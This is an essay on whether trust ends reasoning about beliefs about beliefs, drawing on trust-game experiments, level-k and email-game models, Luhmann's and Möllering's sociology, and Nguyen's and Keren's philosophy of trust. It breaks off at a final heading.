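# Trust as a way of ending higher-order reasoning about another agent's intentions

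## Beliefs about beliefs, and why reasoning about them has to stop

Trust is the willingness to rely on someone who could take advantage of that reliance. Sociologists and philosophers have long suggested that trust saves people some thinking. An agent who depends on another (the truster) can ask what the other (the trustee) will do, then what the trustee believes, then what the trustee believes the truster believes, and so on, with nothing to mark any step as the last. Philosophers call such an endless series a regress. Higher-order reasoning is reasoning that draws on beliefs about beliefs, and the claim is that trust ends it because people who trust stop asking these questions. Game theorists have worried about the same regress for their own reasons, and their tools help specify what trust would stop.

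### A game for two players

Two people, A and B, play a game once and will not meet again. A can leave things as they are, or trust B and let B decide how to divide a larger sum.

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A does not trust | 5 | 5 |
| A trusts and B shares | 10 | 10 |
| A trusts and B keeps | 0 | 15 |

Suppose A and B both care only about money, and A knows this about B. If A trusts B, B gets 15 by keeping and 10 by sharing, so B keeps. A expects this and does not trust B. Each gets 5, although each would have got 10 if A had trusted and B had shared. Game theorists call this way of reasoning, from the last move back to the first, backward induction.

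In practice, A may be unsure what B is like. If A puts the chance that B will share at *p*, trusting is worth 10*p* on average, which is more than the safe 5 whenever *p* is above one half. *p* is a first-order belief, a belief about what the other agent wants or will do.

So far A has needed no higher-order beliefs, but that changes once B's choice depends on what B thinks about A. Suppose B likes to repay kindness but sees no reason to reward a gambler. Then it matters whether B thinks A is generous or merely out for the 10, and A's guess about this is a second-order belief, a belief about what the other agent believes. Or suppose B hates to let people down, a trait economists call guilt aversion. B will share if B believes that A is counting on it. B's belief is also second-order, so to predict B, A needs a third-order belief, namely that B believes that A believes B will share. Higher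 orders arise just as easily. B may wonder whether A put on a show of confidence to make B feel guilty, and A may wonder whether B is wondering about that.

A reasons about higher-order beliefs because the estimate *p* depends on them. When both parties do this, each choosing based on what it expects the other to choose and expect, sociologists call the situation double contingency.

Repeating the game makes higher-order reasoning even more tempting, because B can now act to influence what A will conclude. Ray, King-Casas and colleagues simulated a ten-round trust game in *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games*. In each round, an investor has $20 and can invest any part of it. The investment triples on its way to a trustee, who repays as much as she likes. In one simulated game, the trustee was of a type that felt little guilt about coming out ahead. She received $45 from a $15 investment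 in the first round and sent back $30. The investor's belief that he had met the fair-minded type rose from one half to about three quarters, and investing the full $20 became his most attractive next move. Later she returned much less, he cut his investments, and she tried to coax him back in rounds five and seven. An investor who had asked what she wanted him to believe would have had reason to treat the $30 as weaker evidence that she was fair-minded.

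### What people did with real money

Most later trust games descend from the experiment in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). According to EconPort's handbook page of the same name, thirty-two pairs of students took part, and every player started with $10. The first player could send any part of the $10 to an anonymous partner in another room. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner could return any amount or none. A double-blind procedure kept everyone's decisions anonymous. The pairs played once, so nobody had a reputation to protect or a punishment to fear. If players care only about their own money, and know this about each other, backward induction implies that the first player should send nothing, as in the game of A and B.

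Thirty of the 32 sent something. They sent $5.16 on average, and five of them sent everything they had. Croson and Buchan (1999) report in *Gender and Culture* that trustees returned an average of $4.66, which left trusters with an average loss of about 50 cents. Returns varied widely. EconPort reports that among the 28 trustees whose partner had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than the truster had sent.

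Berg and colleagues then showed a new group a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done, which showed that many trustees had kept the money. The new trusters still sent $5.36 on average, barely more than before, and got back $6.46. The evidence that trustees had become more generous is weak, since the difference in paybacks was significant only at the 10% level.

Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that many later experiments have also found that trusters lose money on average. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent depends, among other things, on whether the partner is simulated. This suggests that senders give at least some thought to who their partner is.

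The amount a person sends does not show what they believe, though. Someone who sends $5 may expect a return, be giving a present, or be following a habit. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* interprets the experiments as a sign that many people expect reciprocity, and Croson and Buchan have some direct evidence for this. They ran the game with 186 students in China, Japan, Korea and the United States and asked the senders how much they expected to get back. Those who expected more had sent more. The senders answered after parting with the money, so some may have formed expectations to fit what they had just done. The simplest interpretation is still that trusters had a first-order belief and acted on it, so trust does not seem to stop people from guessing what the other will do.

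### Three ways of dealing with the regress

In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi found a way to keep the whole infinite series of beliefs about beliefs without having to write it out. He grouped everything private about a player into a "type" and assumed that the players' types come from a probability distribution that all of them know, all know the others know, and so on. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of how artificial agents predict other agents, describe this assumption as the one that resolves the regress in such games.

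Ray and colleagues calculate a player's satisfaction as the money received, minus α times the amount by which the other player is ahead, minus β times the amount by which the player is ahead. This β measures a distaste for inequality that doesn't depend on what anyone expected, so it differs from guilt aversion. In the game of A and B, if B keeps, B has 15 and is 15 ahead, which is worth 15 − 15β. If B shares, both have 10 and nothing is subtracted. B therefore shares when β is greater than one third. Suppose it is common knowledge that 60% of people have a β above one third. A then believes there is a 60% chance that B will share. B knows that A believes this, A knows that B knows it, and the number is the same 60% at every higher level. Trusting is worth 6 to A, so A trusts.

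An equilibrium in such a game is a set of strategies in which each player does the best they can given their beliefs and what the others do. This moves the regress into the assumption that the players share a distribution, and leaves unexplained how two strangers came to share it. Albrecht and Stone consider the set-up rather impractical for an agent dealing with unknown others. Finding such equilibria is also NP-hard in general, as Ray and colleagues point out, so no known method stays quick as the games grow.

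A blunter approach is to cut the series off. In level-*k* models, a level-0 player follows a simple rule or acts at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. Everyone assumes that their partner thinks one step less deeply than they do, which cannot be true of everyone at once. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) relax this assumption in their cognitive hierarchy model, which lets players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. They fitted the model to a large body of experimental data and estimated an average of 1.5 steps. The model assumes that levels follow a Poisson distribution, so a mean of 1.5 puts about 22% of people at no steps, 33% at one, 25% at two and less than 7% at four or more.

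The standard demonstration is a guessing game called the beauty contest. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so no sensible pick is above 67. If everyone sees that, no sensible pick is above 44, and so on down to zero. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, count at least twelve such steps before the number falls below 1. People who play once mostly choose between 20 and 35. A player who assumes the others will average 50 lands in that range by taking one step from there (33) or two (22). With practice over several rounds, the picks drift towards zero, but nobody has to reason twelve steps deep at any one time.

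The game of A and B does not support explaining trust in the same way, as a failure to think far enough ahead. If A thinks B will decide by tossing a coin, trusting is worth exactly 5 and A has no reason to prefer either option. If A takes one more step and supposes that B picks whatever pays B most, A can already see that B will keep. Reaching mistrust takes at most two steps, which most people can manage, so the senders in the 1995 experiment can hardly have missed the danger just because it was too many levels away. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry on *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, lists a re-run by Ortmann and colleagues (2000), who varied how they presented the game and prompted players to reason strategically. The original results proved fairly robust to both changes.

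Over many rounds, however, a short chain of reasoning can benefit both players. Suppose A and B play their game ten times and both in fact care only about money. In round ten B will keep, and A can predict this with only the first-order belief that B is greedy. In round nine B could share to win A's trust in round ten, unless B believes that A already expects B to keep in round ten. To rule out this motive for sharing, A has to believe that B believes that A believes B is greedy, which is a third-order belief. Each earlier round adds two more levels, so in the first round A needs a nineteenth-order belief. Perfect reasoners who share all this knowledge get 5 each in every round, while players who can't reason through all the levels may do much better.

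Simulations of some games support the same conclusion. Albrecht and Stone report that de Weerd and colleagues had artificial agents play repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiate with one another, and found no significant benefit from reasoning deeper than two levels. In the ten-round simulations of Ray and colleagues, level-1 investors earned the most against a cooperative trustee, ahead of level-2 investors. These results are limited to particular games and programmed players, but they make it less plausible that an agent who stops early must do worse.

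The remaining approach is to establish all the levels at once. A fact is common knowledge among a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement made aloud in front of both players can achieve this without either having to hold every level in mind. Each hears it and sees the other hear it, and can work out any further level when needed. Common knowledge requires an event that is open to everyone in this way. A truster often has no such event to rely on, and B's intentions in particular are not publicly visible.

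### Why many levels may be no better than few

Ariel Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that without a public event, two people who exchange confirmations can completely fail to get close to common knowledge.

Two players each choose between a safe action and a bold one. Usually, both do best to play safe together. Sometimes there is an opportunity, and if both then act boldly, each gains 10. Anyone who acts boldly alone loses 15. (Rubinstein used letters for the payoffs. The exact numbers don't matter as long as the loss exceeds the gain.) Only player 1 learns whether there is an opportunity. If there is, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's computer, which confirms it automatically. Player 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say one in ten, and the exchange ends when one does. Each player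 then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action.

A player 2 whose machine has received nothing will think the ordinary state much more likely, expect player 1 to play safe, and play safe too. Suppose player 1 knows that the opportunity is there, and her machine has sent one message but received no confirmation. Either the message was lost (probability 0.10), or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). There is therefore about a 53% chance that the message was lost and player 2 is playing safe. Acting boldly would bring player 1 at best 0.47 × 10 − 0.53 × 15, or roughly −3.2, while playing safe brings 0, so she plays safe. A player 2 whose machine has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more faces the same odds about player 1, and plays safe for the same reason. The same argument applies after any number of messages.

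Each message that gets through adds a level: player 2 knows of the opportunity, player 1 knows that player 2 knows, and player 2 knows that too. But no finite number of messages gets the players the payoff of 10 that they could have had after one public announcement. Ray and colleagues mention a proof that a finite hierarchy of beliefs can come arbitrarily close to the equilibrium of an infinite one. Rubinstein's game is a reason not to conclude from this that, in every game, many levels are nearly as good as infinitely many.

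The result depends on the payoffs. If the loss from acting alone were much smaller than the 10 at stake, player 1 could reasonably risk acting after the first message, and the argument would not get started. Rubinstein also found it hard to believe that real players would hold back after a long exchange of confirmations. People arrange to meet by email, confirm once, and turn up. By the strict argument, one confirmation doesn't justify turning up, yet they are right to do it. Adding more levels of belief cannot explain why they act, so something else must let them stop reasoning.

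### How many levels people can manage

Most people can follow beliefs about beliefs for only a few steps, so they never have to decide whether to go on forever. Psychologists used to think people could go further. In earlier experiments, people read a short story about several characters and then judged statements about what one character thought another thought a third wanted. Most adults seemed to cope with four or five levels of this nesting, and a fair number with more.

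Wilson and colleagues noticed that readers could often answer these questions correctly without following the whole chain. For one question meant to require nine levels, fourteen of the sixteen ways of stopping partway led to the same answer as the full chain. The researchers wrote new stories in which the characters' beliefs differ more, so that most shortcuts give a wrong answer. In one, a child's drawing keeps moving around the house, and the reader has to say where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is. Readers chose from seven answers, so guessing would succeed 14.3% of the time.

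Wilson and colleagues' participants scored 80% on level-five questions of the old kind but 17% on the new ones, and a bonus of $4 made no difference. A fresh group that saw only the new stories scored 15%, about what guessing would give. Another group scored 45%. They were offered a bonus of £10, encouraged to take as long as they wanted and to use pen and paper, and given easier questions that built up to the fifth level one step at a time. The researchers cannot tell which of these aids helped, since everyone in the group had all of them. Even with the aids, levels one and two were the only levels at which a majority got both stories right.

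This is less surprising given how quickly the number of possible states of mind grows. With two people and two things that either might believe, there are four at level one, and the number doubles with every level, reaching 64 at level five. With three people, the same formula gives 1,536 at level five.

The samples were small, with 30 people per group in the second study. Readers also had to keep track of five characters and a page of plot in each story, whereas A has only B to think about and already knows the payoffs. A truster can probably reason a step or two further about one familiar partner than these readers could about several unfamiliar characters. Nothing in the results suggests that people reason through many steps without paper, time and motivation.

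So the regress always stops, with or without trust. Even a very suspicious A reaches a limit, probably around the second or third level. If trust explains anything, it must explain why people stop *when they could have gone on*, or why they stop content instead of worried. Wilson and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they call dodging, that people may often get by without working out anyone's thoughts at all. Someone who thanks a bus driver for a ticket may be using insight into the driver's mind or may just be saying thank you.

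### Modelling, questioning and checking

"Stopping" can mean at least three things, and writers on trust do not always say which they mean. A may stop working out what B believes, stop doubting B's motives, or stop verifying what B has done.

Modelling another person's beliefs, questioning their goodwill and checking their conduct often occur separately. Someone choosing a birthday present for a husband or wife may think hard about what the other expects, and about what the other thinks *they* expect, without doubting anybody's goodwill. A shopkeeper may count the till every evening as a matter of routine, without thinking about what the assistant believes or suspecting theft. A lender with little faith in a borrower's character may stop checking his accounts because she has kept reasoning about his intentions and concluded that he has too much to lose by cheating.

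Evidence about one of these is not necessarily evidence about the others. Wilson and colleagues measured how far people can model other minds, using stories in which the readers had no stake in any character's honesty and nothing to verify. Croson and Buchan found that trusters' expectations correlate with what they send. That finding concerns a first-order belief and does not show whether trusters thought about their partner's beliefs. In Berg and colleagues' game, the sender cannot check on the partner before the partner returns money or keeps it. A sender who hands over all $10 has accepted a risk, but may have done so after a great deal of doubt.

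## Sociology: trust as a way of reducing complexity

While game theorists asked what two perfect reasoners would conclude about each other, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons asked how two people manage to deal with each other at all when each is waiting to see what the other wants. He named this problem double contingency in 1951. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann later took up the problem but rejected Parsons's solution. Luhmann also made the best-known version of the claim that trust simplifies life, but he developed it largely apart from his work on double contingency, which limits how far he supports the view that trust ends higher-order reasoning.

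### Waiting for the other to move

Vanderstraeten (2002), in *Parsons, Luhmann and the Theorem of Double Contingency*, traces how Parsons built his theory on the difference between objects such as food, which have no expectations, and people such as friends, who have expectations and act on them. What A gets out of an encounter with B depends on what A does and on how B responds, and B's response depends partly on what B expected of A. So A has to form a view of what B expects, which is a second-order belief, and B has to do the same about A.

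Suppose two people, A and B, meet in a narrow corridor. Each is happy to pass on either side as long as the other takes the opposite one. If each waits to see what the other will do, neither moves. Thinking harder doesn't help, because what B expects depends on what B thinks A expects. *Unlocking Luhmann* (Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, 2021), a glossary of Luhmann's theory, sums up the general pattern as "I'll do what you want, if you do what I want."

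Parsons thought that a shared culture breaks the deadlock. Two people who grew up with a rule to keep right will both keep right, and neither has to think about the other's thoughts. Words and gestures mean roughly the same to people who share a culture, and they also share norms about which responses are proper. Vanderstraeten objects that this doesn't explain where the shared culture came from. Harsanyi's solution has a similar gap, since it assumes that the players already share a probability distribution.

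Parsons mostly used "contingent" to mean "dependent on something", while Luhmann used it for anything that could have been otherwise. For Luhmann, the problem is that A and B are both free to choose something else and neither can see how the other chooses. He called them black boxes. They never fully understand each other, and they don't need to, because almost any action by one gives the other something to react to. If A drifts towards one wall of the corridor, B can respond to that move, and A can then respond to B's reaction. After a few such moves, their shared history makes some next steps much more likely than others. People get past the deadlock by acting before they have settled what the other expects. Luhmann admitted that a completely open situation never occurs, since people always meet with some assumptions about each other.

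The chain can still grow longer. Christodoulidis (1998), in *Legal Expectations*, quotes Luhmann's remark that people may have to expect expectations of expectations, on many subjects and with many people at once. Institutions such as the law reduce this need. Christodoulidis imagines a spouse who declares that there is no need to look deeper into the other's motives, because there are laws for spouses who behave like that. This person has stopped asking what the other is thinking, and clearly not out of trust. In this part of Luhmann's theory, first moves and settled rules end the kind of reasoning that others have said trust ends.

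### How trust prunes the future

Luhmann's book on trust appeared in German in 1968. Christian Morgner and Michael King set out its argument in their introduction to a revised translation, published in Luhmann's *Trust and Power* (2017). According to Luhmann, the future contains far more possibilities than can ever come about, many of them because other people are free to act unexpectedly. Anyone who tried to work through them all would never decide anything. Trust lets people "prune the future so as to measure up to the present", as Luhmann puts it, by acting now as if only some of these futures could happen.

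Parents going out for the evening could list ten things that a babysitter might or might not do, from falling asleep to inviting friends over. If any combination of these can happen, there are 1,024 possible evenings, even before the parents consider why she might do any of them or what she thinks they would mind. If they trust her, they plan only for the few evenings that end with a sleeping child. Trust reduces the number of possibilities the parents take into account, but the babysitter is as free as she was before, so all the others can still happen.

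Luhmann himself used the babysitter as an example. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, first published in 1988, Luhmann (2000) distinguishes trust from two similar conditions, familiarity and confidence. Familiarity means knowing one's way around. People have it without choosing it, and trust can only develop in a world that is already familiar to them. Confidence means expecting things to go well without considering an alternative. Someone out for a Sunday walk doesn't consider the chance that a car will leave the road and hit them, and someone who leaves the house unarmed every morning has usually not decided against carrying a weapon.

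Trust involves a choice. The buyer of a used car knows it may turn out to be a lemon and could walk away. The parents could stay at home. They take the risk because they want the car or the evening out. Confidence differs from trust in how people react when things go wrong. A pedestrian hit by a car blames the driver, while the buyer of a lemon also regrets buying it. This difference doesn't depend on how likely the bad outcome was.

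The same relationship can change from confidence to trust, or back. Elections may turn people's confidence in politicians into trust, at least if their party wins, and trust can revert to mere confidence if voters decide that their votes make no difference. A patient can see a visit to the doctor as unavoidable or as a risky choice.

Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust complicates the claim that people who trust stop asking questions. In his sense, someone who never wonders what others might do is confident, while someone who trusts has noticed that the other could let them down and has gone ahead anyway. Trust can therefore end a line of questioning only after the questioning has begun. Luhmann does allow that trust can become routine, so that people don't have to ask each time whether the other might let them down.

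In the essay, and in the argument that Morgner and King take from the 1968 book, Luhmann says that trust makes an uncertain future manageable enough to act on. He does not say in either that trust stops people from reasoning about what the other person expects. He did connect trust with such reasoning in *Social Systems*, published in German in 1984, where he described trust and distrust as responses to the risk of dealing with someone who is free to act otherwise. Morgner and King find no attempt to connect the two in his later work.

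Getting from Luhmann to the stronger claim takes an extra step. In some of the futures that A sets aside, B keeps the money because of something B believes about A. If A ignores those futures, A has less reason to work out what B believes. This is plausible, but A may have decided to ignore them only after thinking hard about B's beliefs. The babysitter example is more clearly about checking, since the parents cannot watch her while they are out.

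### Distrust simplifies too

Luhmann treated distrust as a functional equivalent of trust, meaning that it serves the same function in a different way. Parents who assume that every babysitter is careless stay at home and never consider any of the 1,024 evenings. In the game of A and B, an A who takes it for granted that B will keep can stop thinking just as early as an A who takes it for granted that B will share. Trust and distrust therefore differ in what A does next, not in whether they end A's reasoning. The distrustful A takes the safe 5, gives up the chance of 10 and never finds out whether B would have shared.

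Distrust can also take a lot of effort. Luhmann argued in the 1968 book that a distrustful person needs more information but is willing to rely on fewer sources. They may also have to prepare for the harm they expect. A shopkeeper who thinks the assistant is a thief no longer wonders about the assistant's character, but has to count the till, watch the door and perhaps find a replacement.

In the later essay, Luhmann was more concerned with what people fail to do for lack of trust. They see the doctor too late, or they don't invest. His example is wealthy Brazilians, who put their money into superfluous apartment buildings for other wealthy Brazilians rather than into industry. When many people hold back, they may damage the economy or the political system they were wary of. They then become even less confident in it and less willing to take the next risk.

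Having no trust at all differs from distrust. Luhmann argues in *Trust and Power* that a person without any trust could not even get up in the morning, and would be too full of vague dread to form a definite distrust of anything. People can distrust someone in particular because they are not doubting everything else. A suspicious shopkeeper, for example, still relies on the lock on the door and on the police.

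### Between knowing and not knowing

Frederiksen's *Trust* traces social theorists' interest in trust to Georg Simmel, a German sociologist who wrote about it around 1900. Simmel placed trust between knowledge and ignorance. If A knows everything about B, A has no need to trust B, and if A knows nothing, A has no sensible grounds for trust. With partial knowledge, A can form a hypothesis about what B will do that is firm enough to act on. Simmel also thought that some trust contains an element closer to religious faith. People can believe in someone without being able to say exactly what they believe about that person.

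In the game, suppose the evidence leads A to put the chance that B will share at 0.8. That is a good enough reason to trust B, but it leaves one chance in five that A ends up with nothing. Simmel asks how A deals with the remaining uncertainty.

J. David Lewis and Andrew Weigert, two American sociologists, combined Simmel's idea with Luhmann's in *Trust as a Social Reality* (1985). To predict B, A has to gather information about everything that might go wrong, and trust is a quicker and easier way to reach a decision. Lewis and Weigert argued that trust starts from knowledge about B but goes beyond what that knowledge supports. An emotional bond makes this leap easier and makes betrayal more painful. They also thought that A trusts more easily when other people appear to be doing the same. A belief that others trust is a belief about beliefs, so on their account trust partly depends on the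 sort of belief it is supposed to make unnecessary.

Guido Möllering, who studies trust in and between organisations, named the leap "suspension" in a 2001 article. A first interprets the available evidence, such as past experience, B's reputation and B's manner. Suspension then takes A from this interpretation to a favourable expectation. A brackets whatever remains unknown and treats the interpretation as if it were certain, although the doubts remain. For example, parents who have asked a neighbour about the babysitter know something about her past evenings but nothing about tonight. They go out anyway, though they could still list the things that might go wrong.

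Suspension is the closest these sociologists come to the idea that trust ends a regress. The series of questions never ends, and A acts with the remaining ones unanswered. Suspension would also describe people who confirm a meeting once by email and then turn up. But Möllering means every kind of doubt, including whether the babysitter knows what to do in a fire, and he gives no special place to beliefs about beliefs.

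### What happens when people withhold trust

If trust spares people a lot of thinking, they should have to think more when it is missing. Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist who studied the unspoken rules of everyday life, asked his students to break some of those rules and see what happened.

Garfinkel used the word "trust" more broadly than Luhmann. In a chapter published in 1963, he argued that players of a game expect its basic rules to bind them, expect the same rules to bind the other player, and expect the other player to expect all this of them. The third is a higher-order expectation, but players rarely reason their way to it. They take all three for granted at once. Since nobody decides to do so, this is closer to what Luhmann calls confidence.

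In one exercise, students each invited someone to play noughts and crosses and go first. The student then rubbed out the other player's mark, moved it to a different square and made a mark of their own, without giving any sign that this was unusual. Many players were bewildered or annoyed and demanded an explanation. Players who decided that this must be a new game took it more calmly than those who kept trying to make sense of it as noughts and crosses.

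Once the student had broken the rule, the other player had to ask what the student was up to, which had not come up while both were following it. This supports the view that shared expectations save people from modelling each other. It supports Parsons as much as it supports theorists of trust, though, because the players had relied on a rule that everybody knows, and the other player may have had no opinion about the student's character.

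In the other exercise, Garfinkel told students to hold a conversation while assuming that the other person had hidden motives for everything they said and was trying to trick them. Students found this hard to keep up. They felt they were playing a part and often did not know what to do next. One student put so much effort into staying distrustful that she could no longer follow the conversation. She also could not think how the other person might be deceiving her, because the topics were so trivial.

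Her difficulty suggests that looking for a motive behind every remark takes up attention people need for the conversation itself. Still, the students were reporting on their own class assignments, with no comparison group. They also had no grounds for suspicion and had to invent some, which may be more tiring than real distrust. Someone who has caught a friend lying knows what to doubt, and a real sceptic could decide that the friend is a liar and stop listening, which would take hardly any effort.

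### An effect without a mechanism

Saying that trust reduces complexity describes its effect but doesn't explain how people manage to ignore possibilities they know about, or why A trusts B and not C. Parents who toss a coin to decide whether to go out, or who always stay in on Tuesdays, also avoid thinking about 1,024 possible evenings. The usefulness of trust to the parents doesn't explain it either, because peace of mind would be just as useful to them if the babysitter were dangerous.

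Morgner and King largely accept the description. They write that Luhmann "offers no explanations as such" and instead describes processes in his own concepts. Luhmann says in the essay that a conceptual distinction is not yet an empirical theory, and he calls for research into the conditions under which losses of trust and confidence stop reinforcing each other.

Luhmann's method is still useful because it starts from a problem and compares the ways people solve it, which lets him predict what should happen when one solution fails. People who lose trust should either replace it with something else, such as contracts, supervision or outright distrust, or give up the activity. Researchers could test this prediction. An evolutionary model that cites his work goes further by assigning a payoff loss to checking, so the amount that trust saves can be calculated.

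Möllering's concept of suspension resolves only part of the objection. It places the leap between interpretation and expectation, and describes the state of mind of someone who has made it. But it doesn't explain what triggers the leap or how much evidence a person needs first, which makes it difficult to predict who will suspend their doubts about whom.

### Is trust a calculation?

Rational-choice theorists do have an answer to the question why A trusts B. James Coleman, an American sociologist who borrowed heavily from economics, treated trust as a bet in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). A should trust when the chance of gaining, times the gain, is greater than the chance of losing, times the loss:

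*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that B is trustworthy, *G* is what A gains if B is, and *L* is what A loses if B isn't. In the game of A and B, both *G* and *L* are 5, so the threshold is one half, as before. In Berg and colleagues' experiment, a sender who hands over all $10, which is tripled to $30, and hopes to get back half of that stands to gain $5 and to lose $10. This sender should be more than two thirds sure that the receiver is trustworthy before sending the money.

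Luhmann wanted to keep trust separate from this sort of reasoning. He held that trust is possible only when the potential damage may exceed the advantage sought, and that otherwise the decision is a matter of rational calculation. By this standard the sender of $10 is trusting and A in the game is not, because A can lose exactly as much as A can gain. But Coleman's formula covers both cases. A larger potential loss means that A needs a higher *p*, but the calculation is no harder. Luhmann's condition therefore does not mark the point where calculation stops. He also accepted calculation in practice, writing with some approval of merchants who learn from experience, follow the news and decide on a judicious mixture of trust and distrust.

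Russell Hardin, an American political scientist, described trust as a belief about the other person's interests. A trusts B if A thinks B has their own reasons to take A's interests into account, usually because B wants the relationship to last. To reach this belief, A may have to consider what B hopes to get from A in future and what B thinks would put A off. On Hardin's account, trust can therefore be the conclusion of higher-order reasoning, which makes it hard to see how trust could also prevent such reasoning.

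The economist Oliver Williamson agreed that business partners calculate, but argued in a 1993 article that calling a well-calculated risk "trust" only adds confusion. He kept the term for a few close relationships, such as those between family members, friends or lovers, in which people don't monitor each other and are inclined to forgive. Constant calculation would spoil these relationships. In his view, trust does stop people calculating and checking, but it is rare and has little to do with commerce. Some philosophers go further and treat trust in general as an attitude of not questioning.

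The calculating accounts are weak because they don't explain how A arrives at *p*. Coleman's formula can be used only once A has a value for it. If B's choice depends on what B believes about A, then working out *p* starts the regress again. Nor can A calculate when to stop, since A would also have to calculate how long to spend on that. Something other than calculation has to end the process, but it need not be trust, since A may run out of time or follow a habit.

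So A may well do both. The parents can compare references and work out the odds when they choose a babysitter, and then stop thinking about it once she has arrived. A change in the stakes would show whether they are still calculating. Suppose the sender's possible loss rises from 10 to 20 while the hoped-for gain stays at 5. By Coleman's formula the sender now has to be more than 80% sure, so someone who was 70% sure should stop sending. Someone who had suspended their doubts might not redo the calculation. Croson and Buchan found that trusters who expected more had also sent more. This does not show whether those trusters were still calculating, because Möllering's truster also ends up with a favourable expectation. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to raise the stakes after people have decided to trust, keep their estimate of the partner the same, and see who reconsiders.

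## Philosophy: trust as not questioning

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that one thing people mean by trusting someone to do something is having an attitude of not questioning that they will do it. For example, someone who keeps sending money after the stakes have risen may have stopped asking whether the partner will pay, which would be trust in this sense, or may have recalculated the risk.

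The attitude combines two dispositions. If A trusts B to share, A tends to accept straight away that B will share, and to brush off doubts about accepting it. Nguyen models this on the philosopher Richard Holton's account of willpower, in which a resolution is an intention to do something plus a second intention not to let anything deflect the first. Even ordinary intentions have some inertia. Someone who has chosen a restaurant for tonight doesn't reconsider because of a small change in their bank balance, but would if the restaurant caught fire. Similarly, a worry that would have lowered A's estimate of B last week, when A was still deciding, may not be enough to reopen the matter today.

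A may question B at length before coming to trust B. But if A reviews the evidence every morning and concludes each time that B will share, A does not yet trust B in Nguyen's sense, however likely A thinks B is to share. Nguyen noticed the difference after another driver swerved across a country road and hit him head-on. Afterwards, he thought no worse of the average driver and relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer drive without worrying about them. This is one man's recollection, and he may simply have been frightened. If his account is right, though, a person can start or stop questioning while the first-order belief stays the same.

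Nguyen's account fits distrust less well than trust. He takes distrust to be active questioning, and between trust and distrust he places a neutral state, in which a person is open to questions but isn't looking for them. If A takes it for granted that B will keep the money, though, A doesn't ask questions either. Nguyen can say that A doesn't trust B because A isn't relying on B, but none of his three states describes settled distrust.

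### Trusting a rope

Most philosophers who write about trust start from Annette Baier's 1986 distinction between trusting and merely relying. Nguyen illustrates it with a lecturer who notices that a colleague walks past the door every day at five to twelve, and uses this as a signal to leave for class. The lecturer would have no grounds for complaint if the colleague stayed at home one day, but could feel betrayed if the colleague had promised to knock and then didn't. Baier thought that only trust can be betrayed, and that people can rely on objects but not trust them.

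Nguyen agrees that feeling betrayed is a sign of trust, but he thinks objects can betray us too. Earthquake survivors write of feeling betrayed by the ground. They still have to rely on the ground as much as before, so they must have lost something other than reliance. Many philosophers have told Nguyen that this is an odd way to talk. He admits it may be a metaphor, but thinks the metaphor still needs explaining.

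Nguyen's explanation is that people treat some things almost as parts of themselves. He and his wife keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without asking who added an item or why. He treats the list as he treats his own memory. People feel let down when their memory fails, even though it has no goodwill toward them.

People can't simply decide to trust in this unquestioning way. A novice climber may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use and still be unable to stop thinking about the rope breaking. The climbing teacher Arno Ilgner has novices jump off just above their last anchor point, over and over, until falling bores them. By the fiftieth jump they have learned little more about the rope, but they can concentrate on the climb.

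Nguyen argues that a limited agent needs this attitude because people often reason in chains too long to hold in mind at once. They work out one part, forget how they did it, and build on the conclusion they remember. If they rechecked every remembered conclusion, they would never finish. Other people also tend to tell them things without giving the reasoning, and nobody could check all of that either. This is a good argument that everyone has to stop questioning something, but it doesn't help A decide whether to stop questioning B.

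Trusting a rope cannot end higher-order reasoning, because a rope has no beliefs to reason about. But Nguyen's account supplies the missing step between Luhmann's view and the claim about the regress. A wanted to know what B believed only to estimate the chance that B would share. If A stops asking whether B will share, A no longer needs that estimate or the second- and third-order beliefs that would have improved it.

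### Leaving evidence aside

Arnon Keren, in *Trust and Belief*, explains trust through preemptive reasons, an idea from Joseph Raz's theory of authority. A preemptive reason replaces other reasons instead of being weighed along with them. For example, two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator have a reason to follow the ruling and a reason to stop arguing from the points the arbitrator has already considered. On Keren's account, a truster believes that the trustee is trustworthy, and this belief gives the truster a reason not to rely on other evidence about whether the trustee will do what they are trusted to do.

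Suppose A trusts B and then hears a rumour that B is short of money this month. Someone who was only estimating B's reliability would lower the estimate a little. On Keren's account, A has a reason to disregard the rumour. But a rumour that B cheated someone last month raises a problem, because it also counts against B's trustworthiness. If A's belief that B is trustworthy could preempt even this evidence, nothing could correct that belief.

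Keren also describes trust as declining to take precautions, which is close to the view of the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster. Paul Faulkner's *The Problem of Trust* (2017) quotes a 2007 passage in which Elster describes trusting as lowering one's guard, even though the other person could do something that would seem to justify precautions. Faulkner's own examples include leaving a closed diary on the desk where one's partner will see it, and not asking for a second quote when a mechanic says the car needs a lot of work.

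Elster describes trust in terms of what people do. Someone could leave the diary on the desk and spend the day at work wondering whether their partner is reading it. They have stopped checking but are still questioning, so Elster would count them as trusting, but Nguyen would not. On Keren's account, someone who trusts can have good grounds for ignoring a piece of evidence and still, like the novice climber, fail to put it out of mind.

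### Too much to work out

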